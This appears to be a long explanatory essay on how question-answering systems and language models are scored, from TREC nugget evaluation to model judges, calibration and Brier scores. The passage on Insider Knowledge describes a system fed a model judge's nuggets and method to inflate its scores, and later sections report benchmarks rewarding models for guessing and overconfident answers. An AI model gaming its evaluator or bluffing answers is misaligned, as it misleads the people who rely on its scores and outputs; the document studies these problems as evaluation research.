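OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, had similar trouble. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Most of the questions they removed were repetitive, unbalanced in topic or linked to websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content. But when they checked the remaining 1,218 against their sources, they dropped another 145, about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. They also corrected some answers, including dates that were more or less precise than the question required.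 NIST had also dropped eleven faulty questions from TREC-9 before computing the final scores.

Selecting hard questions makes the problem of wrong answer keys worse. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong key passes that filter easily, because correct answers to it are marked wrong. The check against sources was therefore essential.

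TREC's lesson about absolute scores also applies to short answers. Haas and colleagues replaced many exact numbers in the answer key with ranges, so that 8,333 UN volunteers would count as correct when the official figure was 8,282. This change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4.

A language model marks each response to SimpleQA Verified as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with no equivalent of TREC's "not exact" grade. It ignores everything in a response beyond the answer itself, unless the rest contradicts the key. This suits chatbots, which usually explain their answers, but a response can now contain false statements on other points and still earn full credit. Haas and colleagues trace the benchmark to other question sets and cite no TREC paper, so its similarity to TREC does not show that TREC influenced it.

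The results table marks statistically significant changes between the old benchmark and the new one, but it gives no margins of error for the models' scores. GPT-5 is second with 52.3 and OpenAI's o3 is third with 51.9. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so these two models are effectively tied. On plain accuracy, o3 is slightly ahead.

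Other recent papers do better on some points, though these few examples can't show how common each practice is. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), two annotators check each entry independently, and a third settles disputes they can't resolve. This is close to NIST's procedure, but these annotators check the answer key, whereas TREC's assessors read the systems' responses. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims from peer reviews, the automatic labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims.

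Careful statistics don't help much if the measure is poor. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) includes significance tests and effect sizes for four models on 11,515 questions from Reddit. But one of its measures is word overlap with a reference summary, on which no model reached 8%. With so many questions, the differences in overlap between models are almost certainly real, but they may reflect wording more than accuracy.

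TREC's requirement for a supporting source has survived best in tests of search and longer answers. TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track still requires citations. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators decided whether web evidence supported each of 300 claims that software had also labeled, with the option to say they couldn't tell. Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the software's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. The software was too strict, much as NIST's document lists had been.

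*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that every benchmark specify whether its labels measure agreement with a reference or factual correctness, because markers can agree perfectly on whether an answer matches the reference without establishing whether it is true. TREC-9 had made that choice explicit in its rule on documents that were wrong.

In SimpleQA Verified, the sources are now in the answer key instead of the response. The people who wrote the original questions had to supply links supporting each answer, but models answer without searching and don't have to cite anything. This is reasonable because the benchmark is meant to measure what a model remembers, and models with search tools get nearly everything right. But it also means that a correct guess earns the same credit as an answer the model could have supported.

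## Marking long answers by the facts they contain

A paragraph explaining who Colin Powell is can be mostly right but omit something important and include a lot of irrelevant detail. Markers have to give partial credit, and they may disagree about how much. AQUAINT's definitions pilot addressed this by breaking the answer into individual facts, called nuggets, and some tests of language models still use nearly the same method.

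### The definitions pilot

NIST's assessors found the pilot's 25 subjects by searching news stories, and wrote their own definition of each in a paragraph or two. Each system returned a list of text fragments, most important first. Voorhees set no limit on the number of fragments or their length, but the six contractors knew that irrelevant text would lower their scores.

Two assessors marked each response, one of whom had written the question. In the first round, they gave every response a mark out of 10 for content and another for organization. Both ranked system F first and system A second, but they disagreed about the order of four of the 28 possible pairs of systems. The organization marks caused most of the problems. For example, assessors had different default marks for a response with only one fragment, which can't be in the wrong order.

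In the second round, each assessor listed the nuggets for a question, drawing on the question writer's definition and all the systems' responses. The assessor then decided which nuggets were vital and marked where each one appeared in each response. A repeated nugget counted once. This time the two assessors' scores ranked only one pair of systems differently, D and G, which were almost tied.

| System | Score from the question's writer | Score from the other assessor | Average length in characters |
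|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.688 | 0.757 | 936 |
| A | 0.606 | 0.687 | 1,121 |
| D | 0.568 | 0.669 | 282 |
| G | 0.562 | 0.671 | 165 |
| E | 0.555 | 0.657 | 534 |
| B | 0.467 | 0.522 | 1,237 |
| C | 0.349 | 0.384 | 85 |
| H | 0.330 | 0.365 | 34 |

As with short answers, the ranking was more trustworthy than the scores. The second assessor scored every system higher, by up to 0.11. The agreement on rankings is impressive because it covers the choice of facts as well as the matching. But the ranking was also fairly easy to reproduce, because there were only eight systems and some of them were far apart.

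### Why length costs so little

The natural measure of coverage is recall, the share of the vital nuggets that a response contains. If recall were the only measure, a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection. Recall is therefore usually paired with precision, the share of the returned facts that are correct, but this requires counting every fact in the response. Assessors had tried this before the pilot and found it unworkable. It is hard to say, for example, how many facts are in the fragment "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'".

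Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute, an idea borrowed from the evaluation of automatic summaries. The score had four parts:

- Recall: R = vital nuggets found / vital nuggets on the list.
- Allowance: 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every nugget found, vital or not.
- Precision: P = 1 if the response is within the allowance, and otherwise P = 1 − (length − allowance) / length.
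- Final score: F = (b² + 1)PR / (b²P + R), with b = 5.

A non-vital nugget raises the allowance but doesn't count toward recall. The intention was that systems should neither gain nor lose by including one.

For the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets. The three vital ones were his work as an actor, his accident, and his treatment or therapy. The others were his activism on spinal cord injuries, his autobiography, and his activism on embryo research. One system's response covered his acting, his accident, and his spinal cord activism. It included two of the three vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3. Its three nuggets allowed it 300 characters, and it used about 170, so its precision was 1. The final score was (26 × 2/3) / (25 + 2/3), or about 0.675.

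If the system had padded the same response to 600 characters, its precision would have fallen to 0.5, but its final score would still have been about 0.658. At 3,000 characters, ten times the allowance, the score would have been about 0.55.

The formula is easier to understand when rearranged as 1/F = (1/26)(1/P) + (25/26)(1/R). Precision has a weight of 1/26 and recall 25/26, so padding an answer is worthwhile if it adds one more vital nugget. If the 3,000-character response also mentioned Reeve's therapy, its recall would be 1 and its score 0.80, well above the concise version's 0.675, though plenty of readers would prefer the concise version.

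Voorhees acknowledged that the value of 5 was arbitrary. It reflected the emphasis on content in the first round and the crudeness of length as a measure of precision. With smaller values of b, system G, which gave terse answers, rose from fourth place to first, and the long-winded system B fell from sixth to last. The choice of b changed the ranking much more than the choice of assessor did. Whatever the value of b, a false statement affects a system's score only through its length, just as a true but irrelevant one does.

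### From one opinion to a vote

NIST used the method at TREC the same year. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track* lists definitions as one of three question types that NIST scored separately before combining the scores. Marton and Radul's *Nuggeteer* (2006) reports that the answer keys for the 50 definition questions had 207 vital nuggets and 210 "okay" ones. With only about four vital nuggets per question, an assessor's decision about one of them could change a system's recall on that question by a quarter.

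Some of those decisions were debatable. Marton and Radul reproduce a 2005 answer key for the physicist Enrico Fermi. The assessor marked as "vital" that Fermi named the neutrino, built the first nuclear reactor, and called the atomic bomb an evil thing. His first controlled nuclear chain reaction and his part in developing the bomb were only "okay". A response that mentioned only the chain reaction and the bomb would have had zero recall and a final score of zero, while one that gave only his opinion of the bomb would have had a recall of one third.

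Marton and Radul note that the median scores of systems at the time were often zero, which makes it impossible to tell a near miss from a useless answer.

The remedy, known as a nugget pyramid, came from research on summaries, where Nenkova and Passonneau had weighted each piece of content by how many human-written summaries included it. For question answering, several assessors independently label every nugget vital or okay, and a nugget's weight is its number of "vital" votes. Recall is then the "vital" votes for the nuggets found divided by the "vital" votes for all the nuggets. Suppose nine assessors had labeled the nuggets in the Fermi key and cast 31 "vital" votes, including eight for the chain reaction and seven for the bomb. The response that previously scored zero would have a recall of (8 + 7)/31, or 0.48.

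TREC adopted voting in 2006 for the ciQA topics and for the open-ended last question in each series. Dang and colleagues found that this made the evaluation more stable and distinguished systems better than relying on one assessor's opinion of importance. The vote did not cover the list of nuggets itself, which could also be faulty. In the key for an analyst's question about Colombian businesses funding paramilitaries, two of the three vital nuggets are nearly the same: a paramilitary commander claims growing support from businesses, and right-wing militias enjoy growing support from businessmen. A system that found the commander's claim probably earned credit for both.

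### Matching words automatically

Long answers were even harder to mark automatically than short ones, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman's program Pourpre, released in 2005, matched the words in a response against the assessor's description of a nugget and gave partial credit according to the overlap. Marton and Radul's program, Nuggeteer, marked each nugget as present or absent, as an assessor would, and reused any human decision already recorded for the same text.

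Marton and Radul compared Nuggeteer's rankings with the official ones for 2003 to 2005 and found that Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.85 and 0.90. Pourpre did about as well for 2003 but reached only 0.6 to 0.7 for 2005. These figures somewhat overstate how well the programs work, because the builders of both had chosen the threshold for a match that worked best on the same data. Marton and Radul concluded that they had overfitted their threshold and that small differences in tau between the programs meant little.

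Word matching could also give an answer credit for a fact it did not contain. An experimental version of Nuggeteer credited a fragment about Aaron Copland's "American-sounding" music with the nugget that he was born in Brooklyn in 1900. The fragment mentioned neither the place nor the year, but it shared many words with another response, which had mentioned Brooklyn later in the same sentence.

The program could also fail to credit correct answers in unfamiliar wording. Marton and Radul spent about six hours correcting its decisions on the best "other" answers of 2005, and were often tempted to add nuggets that the assessors had left out. They later learned that a student at the University of Maryland had produced those answers by hand.

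### AutoNuggetizer

In 2024, systems in TREC's new track on retrieval-augmented generation wrote answers of up to 400 words to queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. The organizers' software, AutoNuggetizer, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to do the assessors' work of writing the nuggets and looking for them in the answers.

This link to AQUAINT is documented, and it is the clearest for any of the programs' methods. In *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) quote the instructions that Voorhees published for TREC 2003, which define a nugget in almost the same words as the pilot had. They describe their own work as "refactoring" that method. The work is also connected through Lin, who worked on both Pourpre and AutoNuggetizer, and through NIST, whose assessors supplied the human marks for comparison.

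AutoNuggetizer works in four steps:

1. NIST's assessors, or a model-based program called UMBRELA, identify the passages related to the query.
2. GPT-4o reads the passages ten at a time and keeps revising a list of at most 30 nuggets, each up to 12 words long, in order of importance.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, and the software keeps the top 20.
4. GPT-4o reads each answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all.

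The main score is recall alone, the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports, without the allowance or the F measure. The 400-word limit prevents a system from returning the whole collection. Longer answers still tended to score higher, although one submission that averaged 152 words scored 0.53 and another that averaged 380 words scored 0.40.

The first report covered 21 topics and 45 submissions. For comparison, NIST's assessors edited nuggets the model had drafted and then did all the matching themselves. The tau between the fully automatic ranking and the one from this mostly human process was 0.783, but it averaged 0.518 when calculated separately for each topic.

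One of the topics asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. Pradeep and colleagues show both sets of marks for one answer. GPT-4o found four of the nine vital nuggets on the automatic list, for a score of 0.44, while the assessor found one of the six on the human list, for a score of 0.17. The lists differed partly because the assessor had changed the importance of several nuggets. For example, trading slaves for firearms went from vital to okay, and alliances with European traders went from okay to vital. GPT-4o and the assessor also disagreed about a nugget on both lists, that the rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The answer, which said that they took captives to the coast but didn't mention forts, got credit from GPT-4o but not from the assessor.

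Differences like these partly cancel out over many topics. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56 topics. On 36 of them, assessors again edited the model's drafts, and the tau with the automatic ranking was 0.887, just below the 0.9 that NIST had considered acceptable when it changed assessors in earlier years. On the other 20, assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, as in 2003, and the tau was 0.727. Some of this drop comes from having fewer topics, since 20 of the topics with edited nuggets gave 0.826. The rest suggests that an automatic ranking looks better when compared with a human key that began as a model's draft.

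Matching nuggets proved easier to automate than writing them. When GPT-4o matched nuggets that assessors had edited, the average tau within topics was 0.66, compared with 0.49 when it both wrote and matched the nuggets.

Unlike in the AQUAINT pilot, only one assessor marked each topic, so Pradeep and colleagues couldn't tell how closely two people would have agreed. A tau of 0.49 within topics may be poor, or it may be close to what a second assessor would have achieved.

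In 2025, the track used several models from different developers to write the nuggets, and GPT-4.1 to merge the lists and do the matching. NIST's assessors marked answers to 22 of the long narratives that had replaced the short queries. Upadhyay and colleagues again found that, on the main score, agreement with human marking was weakest when everything was automatic, better when people chose the relevant documents, and best when people also edited the nuggets and the model only matched them.

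But the models were stricter than the assessors in 2024 and more lenient in 2025. In 2024, GPT-4o found full support for 27% of the edited nuggets, while assessors found it for 36%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and the assessors used the same nuggets, but GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to all 20 submissions that the assessors marked, by about 0.09 on average. The submission that the assessors scored highest got 0.39 from them and 0.48 from the model. Correcting for the strictness seen in 2024 would therefore have moved the 2025 scores further from the assessors' scores.

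### The dispute over model judges

A model judge is a language model that marks other systems' answers. The most fundamental objection to it is circularity. Clarke and Dietz, in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), point out that a model deciding whether a document is relevant does the same job as a model that ranks search results. A system's builder can put the judge's method into the system, and the test then measures how closely the system agrees with the judge. In their view, human judgments have a special status because the systems are meant to be useful to people.

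Some experimental evidence supports this. Clarke and Dietz altered existing systems to rank documents with UMBRELA, the same program that judged the systems. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that UMBRELA's agreement with human rankings fell from 0.89 for ordinary systems to 0.63 for the altered ones, and to 0.38 among the top ten. Human assessors also preferred the altered systems to the originals, so the systems had improved, but UMBRELA's scores were a poor guide to how much.

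*Insider Knowledge* tests an extreme case. Dietz and colleagues gave a report-writing system the nuggets a model judge would use to mark it and told it how the judge worked, and its scores rose to between 0.97 and 0.99. When they compared one of these reports with an ordinary one themselves, they couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. They compared only one pair and were not independent assessors, and any test fails if the system taking it already has the answers. The more realistic danger is that a system plans its answer by generating its own nuggets, which overlap with the judge's because a similar model drafted those. Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping both the nuggets and the judge's instructions secret.

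Another complaint is that models write bland nuggets. One automatic nugget about the slave trade was that African rulers benefited from it, which almost any competent answer would include. In *Too Many Questions*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) argue that nuggets like this push all the good systems' scores toward the top of the scale, where the systems are hard to tell apart. They also describe model judges as more lenient than people, which fits the 2025 results but contradicts those of 2024.

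Their solution is to have a model compare pairs of answers, choose a winner, and write questions that the winner answers much better than the loser. They tried this on three TREC tracks from 2025, with at most 20 questions per topic. The new method was best on some official measures, but a combination of several kinds of nuggets did better on others. The worst method's rankings had a tau of about 0.6 with NIST's, and the best method's had about 0.8, which means half as many pairs were in the wrong order. The new method is still circular, because a model chooses the winners.

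In a simpler method from the same study, the model wrote questions from the query alone. This method did surprisingly well on two of the three tracks. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the tests may be too easy for current models, or that models had helped to write the topics. The second explanation is at least partly true for the retrieval-augmented generation track, because its organizers generated the narratives automatically.

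Dietz (2026) warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who check a model's work tend to be anchored by its answer if they see it first. In 2024, NIST's assessors spent about an hour per topic editing the drafted nuggets, so they were not simply approving them. Still, the automatic ranking agreed better with the edited nuggets than with those written from scratch, and Pradeep and colleagues suggest this may be because the drafts influenced the assessors.

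The main argument for model judges is that they save human labor. Writing nuggets from scratch took an assessor about two and a half hours per topic, so the 301 topics of 2024 would have required roughly 750 hours before any marking began. NIST could mark only 45 of the 146 submissions, and only on some topics, whereas AutoNuggetizer marked all of them on every topic. Its developers recommend it for comparing whole systems and warn against using it to diagnose individual answers.

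Supporters can also point to a few consistent results. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, a 2025 survey, found only six studies that compared model judges with human ones, all with a positive correlation. But even a fairly crude judge can achieve a positive correlation when systems differ as much as the 2024 submissions, whose scores ranged from 0.67 to below 0.15. Developers usually want to know which of two good systems is better, and the evidence for model judges is weakest for that comparison.

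The two sides agree more on what to do next. Dietz proposes that people decide which facts matter and that the model only check the answers for those facts, a narrow task it does well. The TREC results from both years support this division. It would also keep most of the time savings, since an assessor would write one list of nuggets per topic instead of reading dozens of answers.

### Rubrics and fact lists outside TREC

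Some newer benchmarks took the idea of nuggets directly from TREC. *FreshStack* (2025) tests how well search systems find technical documents that help answer programmers' questions. GPT-4o breaks accepted answers from the website Stack Overflow into nuggets, which are used to judge whether a document is relevant. The paper traces nuggets to earlier work on question answering and refers to the 2024 TREC track. Lin and Nandan Thakur worked on both the benchmark and the track.

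The better-known rubric benchmarks have a weaker connection to AQUAINT. In OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, 262 physicians wrote criteria for responses to 5,000 health conversations, and GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a response meets. Dietz recommends a similar division of work between people and models. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, so some count more than others, as in a nugget pyramid. One version keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on. These similarities don't show that HealthBench drew on AQUAINT, since examiners marked essays with lists of points long before that program.

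HealthBench also has negative points, which the nugget method never had. Suppose a question about chest pain has three desirable criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points, and a penalty of 8 for advising the patient to wait. A response that meets the first two criteria but gives the bad advice earns 7 of a possible 20 points, or 0.35. In the AQUAINT pilot, the same advice would have lowered the score only by making the response longer.

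In PaperBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. A model marks their work against a rubric of more than 8,000 small requirements, which OpenAI developed with the papers' authors. The rubric's writers weighted the requirements themselves instead of using a vote. This too is a resemblance, but a weaker one, because many of the requirements concern whether code works instead of whether a text contains a fact.

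Language models have also made it practical to count all the facts in a response, which NIST's assessors had found unworkable. FActScore, published by Min and colleagues in 2023, breaks a generated biography into small claims and calculates what share of them Wikipedia supports. Voorhees had to approximate this measure, precision, using the response's length. Precision has the opposite weakness to recall, because a response with only two safe, trivial facts gets a perfect score. A test needs both measures, but AutoNuggetizer's main score keeps only recall.

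## Scoring a system's confidence

In 2002, TREC required systems to rank their 500 answers by confidence, from highest to lowest. Voorhees explained that in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "Don't know", so a system must recognize when it doesn't know.

Ordering answers by confidence is a different skill from knowing how likely each one is to be right. Suppose a student is 90% sure of ten exam answers and 80% sure of ten others, and gets six of the first ten right and two of the others. The student can tell better answers from worse ones but is badly overconfident about both groups. A second student is 50% sure of all 20 answers and gets ten right. This student is well calibrated, because the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right, but the probabilities don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Ordering is useful to someone who can check only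 a few answers, while someone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs a well-calibrated probability.

### TREC's confidence-weighted score

NIST scored only the order. At each rank in a system's list, it calculated the share of answers up to that point that were right, and then averaged these shares over the whole list. For N questions, the confidence-weighted score is:

score = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of (number correct in the first i answers) / i

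Suppose a system answers three of four questions correctly. If its answers are right, right, wrong, right, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4, or about 0.85. If they are wrong, right, right, right, the score is (0/1 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4, or about 0.48. Accuracy is 75% in both cases.

A right answer at the top of the list counts most because it raises the share of right answers at every rank. With 500 questions, it adds about 0.0136 to the score, nearly seven times what it would add to plain accuracy. A right answer in last place adds only 0.000004.

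As a result, a system could rank above one with more right answers. In 2002, the second-placed system had 271 right answers and the third-placed one had 290. Further down the results in Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, one system scored 0.434 with 124 right answers and another scored 0.433 with 152.

*TREC2002 QA at BBN*, by Xu, Licuanan and colleagues, suggests a way to separate the two skills. BBN, a research company that took part in the track, compared each of its scores with the scores that random and perfect ordering would give. Random ordering gives an expected score equal to the system's plain accuracy, *a*. Perfect ordering, with every right answer ahead of every wrong one, gives about *a*(1 − ln *a*). The system with 124 right answers would have scored 0.25 with a random order and 0.59 with a perfect one, so it achieved a little over half of the possible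 gain. The system with 152 could have gone from 0.30 to 0.67, and achieved about a third. So the second system was better at answering, but the first was better at recognizing its right answers, even though their scores were nearly equal.

BBN estimated confidence from how well it had answered questions from earlier years. For example, its answers to questions about people had been right 39% of the time, while its answers to questions about animals had never been right. Two of its three entries also searched the web with Google. One had an accuracy of 28.8% and scored 0.468, while the other had an accuracy of 28.4% but scored 0.499. The entry with the higher score estimated confidence from how often an answer appeared in Google's summaries and whether BBN's own search of the news collection had found the same answer.

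BBN's program calculated a probability for every answer, but TREC scored only the order the probabilities put the answers in. If BBN had halved every probability, or squeezed them all between 98% and 99%, the order and the score would have stayed the same. The score therefore can't detect overconfidence. A system could be almost certain of hundreds of wrong answers, and that certainty wouldn't lower its score as long as it was slightly more certain of the right ones.

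TREC soon dropped the measure. A 2005 results sheet for Arizona State University, in NIST's *QA track, main task results*, lists the accuracy of the system's short answers but no confidence-weighted score.

### When there is no answer

NIST knew of no answer in the document collection for 46 of the 500 questions in 2002, so the correct response to these was "NIL". NIST measured the fraction of a system's NIL responses that were correct (precision) and the fraction of the 46 questions to which the system responded NIL (recall).

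Apart from the system with the highest overall score, the leading systems did badly at this. This was partly because NIST defined NIL as a claim that the collection contained no answer, but many systems returned it when their own search had failed. They put these responses at the end of the list, where a mistake barely lowered their score.

TREC had no response that meant "I don't know". Systems could return NIL to say that the collection had no answer, but a wrong NIL earned the same as any other wrong answer, so a system did best by returning whichever response was more likely to be right. For example, it should have returned a candidate with a 15% chance of being right over NIL if there was a 10% chance that the collection had no answer. But it could place that guess near the bottom of its list to show doubt and still get credit if the guess was right. Most later tests that mark answers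 only as right or wrong don't offer this option.

### The Brier score

ACE's forecasters had to give probabilities, which IARPA scored with the Brier score, the squared error of a forecast. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) trace the score to a 1950 paper. Two versions of the score are common.

The original version adds up the squared errors for all the possible outcomes, including the event not happening, and runs from 0 to 2. The binary version uses only the probability of the event itself and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of a ceasefire by June, and the two sides sign one in May:

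- **Binary version:** (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- **Original version:** (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08

If there had been no ceasefire, the binary score would have been 0.64 and the original score 1.28. On a yes-or-no question, the original score is always twice the binary one.

According to Kokotajlo, ACE used the original version because some of its questions had more than two possible outcomes. On that scale, someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5, and someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32. Current studies of language models often use the binary version, which halves these scores to 0.25 and 0.16, so anyone comparing figures from the two periods has to check the scale first. The best individual in ACE's second year scored 0.14, which would be about 0.07 on the binary scale, though the questions would still differ from those in current studies.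 Percentage improvements, such as ACE's targets, are the same on both scales.

Squaring the errors ensures that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. A penalty equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome would lack this property. Someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a score that only the honest forecast optimizes "strictly proper". *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives this property as a reason to use the Brier score for AI forecasts.

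### Calibration and resolution

A poor Brier score can come from overconfidence, from an inability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, or from both. In 1973, Murphy published a way to separate them. It puts forecasts with the same stated probability into groups and divides the average binary score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error, which Murphy called reliability, is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and how often the group's events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It equals *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of all events that happened, and this is also the score for stating *r* every time.

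Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, and 50 of them happen, so uncertainty is 0.25. One person says 50% every time. The other two sort the events into the same two groups of 50. In one group 40 events happen, and in the other 10 do.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% for one group, 20% for the other | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
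| 100% for one group, 0% for the other | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

A measure that used only the order, as TREC's did, could not distinguish the last two people, and neither could a measure of calibration alone distinguish the first two. The Good Judgment Project covered the distinction in the training it gave some of its volunteers.

The uncertainty term also shows why a Brier score means little without a simple forecast for comparison. If only 10% of events happen, someone who forecasts 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events. Li and colleagues therefore compare each model with a constant forecast equal to the share of "yes" outcomes in their sample, and one small model failed to beat it.

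An experiment on mathematical conjectures gives a clear example of a model whose probabilities ranked problems usefully but were far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, state a probability for each, and then try to solve them. After they removed problems that someone had already solved or that had faulty statements, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 62%, which implied about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

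It solved 3 of the 61 problems it had rated below 70%, 3 of the 17 it had rated from 70% to 79%, and 3 of the 9 it had rated higher. A randomly chosen solved problem had a 71% chance of having a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsolved one, compared with 50% for random ratings. But its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by rating every problem 50%.

Applying Murphy's method to the published results in bands of ten percentage points gives a calibration error of about 0.27, a resolution of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 0.09. Most of the bad score therefore came from overconfidence. The low resolution also shows that the order of the stated probabilities, though useful, helped only a little. Replacing every stated probability with the actual success rate for its band would have lowered the score to about 0.083, only slightly better than the 0.093 from saying 10%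 every time.

The quality of the ranking is uncertain because the model solved only nine problems, some of them with the same argument. The overconfidence is much too large to be bad luck, but the way the model chose the problems probably increased it. The model listed only problems it predicted it would solve, so it likely included many whose difficulty it had underestimated. The ranking could still save effort, because the 17 problems the model rated at 75% or more included four of the nine it solved.

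### Calibration error in current tests

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has models state a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer, and reports each model's calibration error next to its accuracy. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, adopted the same measure and gives the formula. The formula sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, squares the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares weighted by bin size, and takes the square root. Apart from the square root and small differences within bins, this is the calibration part of Murphy's formula. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 10% of them right has an error of 80 percentage points.

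When the exam came out in early 2025, every model tested had an error above 70 points. This figure probably exaggerates how overconfident the models were on ordinary questions, because the organizers had rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right. If the organizers remove those 80 questions, the model is still 80% confident in each of the other 20 answers, but all of them are wrong. The effect is weaker for models that weren't used to select the questions, though different models often fail on the same ones.

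A low calibration error can be misleading too. A model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero. A model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer also has a calibration error of zero, although its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Evaluators therefore have to consider calibration error together with accuracy and some measure of ranking or resolution.

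*Humanity's Last Exam* reports calibration error separately from accuracy, so a model can't raise its accuracy score by reporting its uncertainty accurately. *TCSAlgBench* measures calibration in separate runs and reports it in an appendix.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) makes confidence part of the main result by giving each model a Brier score. Its baseline is 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Five of the 15 models had worse (higher) scores. A model that is right 60% of the time but always 100% confident would score 0.40, even though it knows far more than a random guesser. The best two models and a human tester scored between 0.102 and 0.105, but a single tester is a weak basis for comparing models with people.

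Recent models also differ in how well calibrated they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident in a version that buried the relevant evidence. Across six companies' models, 120 of 167 wrong answers came with more than 80% confidence. That last figure does not by itself show overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model that was 95% confident of everything would give all its wrong answers with high confidence. The 16-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy is better evidence of a problem.

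### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model gets a higher expected score by guessing than by answering "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, and argues that it helps explain why language models make up plausible facts. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may favor models that guess.

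Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. The sample is small, but it includes some of the best-known benchmarks and suggests that confidence rarely counts toward headline scores. TREC's main score in 2002 gave more weight to confidence than most of today's well-known benchmarks do.

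Scoring models on accuracy alone can favor a much less reliable one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA. While o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. Even so, o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

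It is harder to show that marking causes models to make things up. A model first learns to predict text, and the standard penalty for wrong predictions at this stage encourages calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage and less so after reinforcement learning. So later training can damage calibration, but the charts don't show that benchmark marking was the reason.

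Better accuracy alone won't remove the incentive, because some questions have no answer a model could find. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes this point and adds that models can avoid making up answers by declining to answer. TREC had tested a similar ability with 46 questions that had no known answers, though only within one collection of documents.

Some factuality tests already give limited credit for declining to answer. The main score of SimpleQA Verified is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Declining to answer can therefore raise a model's score, but a guess still helps whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current score. A model scoring 52%, about where GPT-5 and o3 stood, benefits from guessing whenever it is more than 26% sure.

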